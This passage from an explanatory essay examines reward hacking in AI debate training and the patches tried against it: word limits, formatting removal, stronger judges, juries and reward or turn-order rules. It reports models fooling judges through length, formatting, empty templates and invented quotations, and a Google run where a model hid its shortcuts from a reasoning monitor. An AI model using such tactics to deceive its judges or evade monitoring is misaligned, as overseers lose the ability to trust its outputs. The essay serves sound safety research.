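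The win rates here are illustrative, and real ones change as both debaters learn. Under the ordinary policy gradient, obfuscation would also need millions of time units to catch up, so the honest phase could last longer than any real training run.

### Shorter and plainer arguments

The simplest patches change how arguments look. In the DeepMind runs, a word limit that applied only to the critic stopped it from winning by length, but also left it less room to explain what was wrong with a solution.

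Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and hope that stronger judges or better rules will allow longer critiques. The drawback could be serious for obfuscated arguments. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate improves verdicts only if the judge can use what the critic has found, and 50 words may be too few to make that possible. Limiting the proposer as well would rule out long arguments, both honest and false.

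Judges' preference for longer arguments can also mislead researchers, who may mistake a wordier debater for a better one if length isn't limited. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) describes early experiments in which it was unclear whether a new protocol or prompt had helped or the judge just liked longer arguments. The researchers ran tournaments between debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words, and found that model judges favoured longer arguments even when these were worse and less persuasive.

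Formatting can also mislead a judge. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a model that learned to format its answers with headings, bullet points, bold text and sections labelled "Key context:". This style led a GPT-4o judge to mark wrong answers as correct. The researchers noticed the problem as an anomaly in a project on teaching models when to decline a question.

They later replaced the judge with a simpler one and never saw the behaviour again. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the exploit depended on the original judge, and a new judge may have other weaknesses.

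A trainer could instead strip the formatting before the judge reads the debate. That would remove the exploit for any judge without changing the argument, so it should have little effect on hidden flaws. A long argument is harder to follow without headings, but the critic could still read the formatted original. Neither the DeepMind team nor the team that trained the Qwen debaters tried this, although critics in the DeepMind runs used bold text and capitals even under a word limit.

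### Stronger judges

Replacing the judge with a more capable model could weaken many exploits at once. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tests how much such upgrades help. It compares four Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax M2 releases on four sets of already labeled answers.

On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to be hard for judges, the smallest Qwen judge changed 32 per cent of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, while the MiniMax judges changed between 11.7 and 14.7 per cent. A measure of how much meaningless padding affected the verdicts fell from 0.547 for the smallest Qwen judge to about 0.13 for MiniMax.

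Many judge upgrades made no clear difference to accuracy. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between one judge and the next in its series, and only two showed an improvement that held up after they corrected for the number of tests. Both were steps from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. On one of the four datasets, the largest Qwen judge was right 76.9 per cent of the time and the smallest 77.9 per cent. A trainer therefore has to test a newer or larger judge on the kind of question the debaters will face before treating it as a patch.

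Nobody trained a debater against these judges, but the remaining bias could still matter. If the padding measure translated directly into extra wins, padding would still spread against the MiniMax judges, though about four times more slowly.

The debate runs described earlier are consistent with this. Critics in the Qwen run still exploited the stronger judge, but more slowly, and weakening the judge sped up hacking in the DeepMind runs.

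Unlike the presentation patches, a stronger judge makes hidden flaws easier to expose, because it can check more steps itself and follow more difficult critiques. But it can't find a flaw that nobody points out if the argument is too long for it to read, and debaters may improve as fast as judges do.

Retraining the judge on its own mistakes is more targeted, but requires someone to recognise the mistakes. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a model that was trained with a debate-based reward to propose research ideas and learned to submit empty templates with phrases such as "your detailed explanation here". The judge could see the real paper's abstract, so it filled in the missing idea itself, found that it matched and gave full marks.

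Average reward stayed near zero for six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose sharply and was close to its maximum by the eleventh. The researchers found the cause by reading samples with full marks, and changed the judge to stop it. Anyone who reads an empty template can see that something is wrong, but a reader can miss the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

### Juries

A jury helps when its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. With five judges, this rises to 94.2 per cent.

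Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes from one model are far from independent. The correlation between errors on LLMBar was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen judges. Under their formula for correlated votes, extra votes add little accuracy when errors are this correlated. If each vote is right 80 per cent of the time and the correlation is 0.7, a majority of three is right 80.5 per cent of the time and a majority of five 80.7 per cent.

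In their test of the smallest Qwen judge, juries of one, three and five votes were right 46.3, 47.5 and 48.2 per cent of the time. This judge was wrong more often than right, so a majority of independent votes would have been slightly less accurate than a single vote. The result therefore shows how little repetition changes, not how much correlation between votes reduces accuracy. Similarly, the eight votes on each debate in the DeepMind runs make the reward less noisy but can't remove an error that the judge makes every time.

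Mixing models helps less than one might expect. Yang and colleagues' mixed juries also did worse than independent judges would have. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a specialised judging model was confident but wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three strong models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek was the same wrong answer. Some of the reference labels may themselves be mistaken, since four judges disagreed with them, but the result suggests that models from different companies are unlikely to catch each other's errors. Zhou's three-model panel also became easier to fool once its verdict was used as the reward.

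Carro and colleagues tested juries in actual debates as part of the 2026 experiments comparing people with AI judges. They collected 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement in three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the subject.

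The rise in human accuracy mentioned earlier, from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, came from people who read a debate and judged it alone. When people instead questioned a single adviser who defended one statement, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then grouped individual verdicts into juries and gave more weight to confident members. Jury accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Most of the gain came from the debate, because individuals in the pooled data were already right 61.3 per cent of the time after reading one. Letting people discuss their verdicts did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

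Results for AI judges were mixed even without a jury. Debate helped GPT-5.2, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief in its instructions, its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent after the debate. In the same test, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent, so some judges do respond to argument, but even Gemini still got most questions wrong.

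No form of voting reliably improved the AI juries, and increasing their size from three to seven judges didn't help. Discussion among copies of the same model mainly favoured whichever answer the majority held. In juries of three, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7 per cent of the time.

Discussion did raise the accuracy of seven-member juries drawn from a pool of five models, from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The jurors also had different personas in their instructions, so it's unclear whether the mix of models caused the improvement.

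Carro and colleagues didn't train the debaters, so their results show how juries handle arguments that weren't optimised to fool them. Juries should help most against exploits that work on only a few members. They help much less against obfuscated arguments, because every member reads the same transcript. If none of them can find the flaw, a unanimous verdict makes the wrong answer look more certain.

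### Rewards and turn order

The team that trained the Qwen debaters proposed two patches for the tactics its critic learned, but had not tested either at the time. One imposes a large penalty when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, and the other has both sides write their final statements at the same time.

Simultaneous statements would stop back-stabbing, because the critic could no longer save its real attack until after the proposer's last reply. They should have little effect on hidden flaws, provided the critic has already had a chance to explain what it found. Arnesen and colleagues used simultaneous speeches and saw no shouting, but their debaters also had assigned answers and equal roles, so the turn order may not be the reason.

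The penalty for spurious objections is riskier. A critic facing an obfuscated argument can't say where it fails, so its objection looks like a spurious one, and the proposer can truthfully reply that the critic has identified no error. If critics learn to stay silent unless they can point to a false step, they will stop attacking many correct answers, but obfuscated arguments will win more easily. Debaters can also try to exploit whoever decides which objections are spurious.

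A milder change is to let debates end in a draw, so that a critic with nothing useful to say doesn't have to invent an objection. Kenton and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, but it did no better than training without a critic.

Another possible change is to have the judge reject any solution with a false step. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, the judge rules only on the final answer. They point out that a critic can then expose a real mistake without settling the debate, because the judge may still have to work out the correct answer itself. Rejecting any solution with a false step would penalize exposed flaws more heavily, but it would also reward nitpicking and wouldn't help with flaws the critic can't find.

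Prover-estimator debate, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, targets obfuscation but does not correct the judge's errors. A trainer would still need other patches for errors involving length, formatting and belief.

| Patch | Exploit it targets | Effect on hidden flaws | Tests in debate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit on critiques | Winning by length | Harder to expose | Worked in the DeepMind runs |
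| Removing formatting | Headings, bold text | Probably little | None in the runs described |
| Stronger judge | Reduces many, removes few | Easier to expose | Slowed hacking |
| Jury | Tricks that fool only some members | Little | Only repeated votes from one judge |
| Penalty for spurious critiques | Attacks on correct answers | Harder to expose | Proposed only |
| Simultaneous final statements | Back-stabbing | Probably little | Only with assigned answers |
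| Prover-estimator rules | None | False arguments gain less, but fragile true ones lose | Only with small models |

### Why honest play might last

An untrained debater already solves many problems correctly, which gives honest play a large head start over obfuscation. On those problems, an argument with a hidden flaw gives the debater no advantage over a sound one. If a patch removes an easy judge exploit, solving the problem may be the best remaining way to win.

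The DeepMind runs with a word limit are the best evidence for this. Once the critic could no longer win by writing more, proposal accuracy stayed close to its peak for many training steps. This held even when the researchers told the debaters to behave badly. In one version, they told the proposer to give wrong answers and the critic to push a weakened judge towards the wrong verdict. Proposal accuracy still peaked at about the same level as with ordinary prompts.

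The critic kept inventing errors, though, and the judge kept accepting them, so verdicts were less accurate than with ordinary prompts. A patch can therefore improve the proposer's answers without making the debate more truthful.

All of this evidence comes from contest mathematics problems, most of which the judge could solve alone. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling plausible arguments from sound ones on subjective questions. They also measured only the final answers, so a proposer may have reached some correct answers through faulty reasoning. In the growth model, accuracy would look stable for a long time even if obfuscation were slowly spreading.

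### How patching can favour hidden flaws

Researchers patch the exploits they notice. They can spot an empty template or a page of capital letters, but not one false step in a 200-step argument. If they keep removing the tricks they recognise, a growing share of the wrong answers that still win will rely on errors they can't spot.

The best direct evidence is still the debates of 2019 and 2020, in which each new rule blocked a dishonest tactic but obfuscated arguments remained. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out how a developer might one day argue that a debate-trained system is safe, treats obfuscated arguments as a problem serious enough to require a protocol that avoids them.

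*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a parallel from outside debate, a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts dropped by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about the run, which was small and not part of any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent. In a similar run without pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts in the first run roughly quadrupled.

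This is only an analogy. The penalty made the model less open about its shortcuts, but researchers could still detect them in its solutions, so the shortcuts weren't obfuscated in the sense used for debate. They also kept earning reward, which a good patch would prevent. The closest equivalent in debate is a judge that penalises boastful language but still accepts the unsupported claim behind it. The debater would learn to make the same claim in a modest tone.

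### Why new exploits may keep appearing

Many exploits fall between crude tricks and obfuscated arguments in difficulty. Suppose that, in the worked example, a second exploit starts at one in a thousand and wins 70 per cent of debates, as often as obfuscation does. It overtakes honest play after ln(500) / 0.1, or about 62 time units, less than half the time obfuscation needs. A trainer who patches it may then face a third. As long as some remaining exploit is more common in the debater's output than obfuscation and wins as often, training will reach that exploit first.

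The best evidence about a long series of patches comes from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026). Researchers trained models in simulations of rule systems, including pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, and added new rules as the models found loopholes. They continued for 100 rounds in five of these simulations. The highest scores mostly came early, but the models kept finding new loopholes until the end.

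Many of the new rules targeted the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism. The models adapted to the rules' wording, and later outputs often used the same mechanism while looking more compliant. The researchers conclude that exploitation persists unless a patch repairs the reward function. These simulations had no opponent, and a debate critic might expose some of the later loopholes. Still, the results suggest that repeated patching can make exploits subtler long before fooling the judge requires an obfuscated argument.

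For debate, repairing the mechanism means checking what the judge used to accept without checking. In the DeepMind runs, the critics that invented quotations also used capitals and bold text, and banning the capitals would leave the false quotations in place. A simple program could compare every quotation with the solution, as the software in the science fiction debates did with the stories. It would detect an invented quotation whatever the critic's tone. The critic could still quote a genuine line misleadingly, and the judge would have to read the surrounding lines to catch that.
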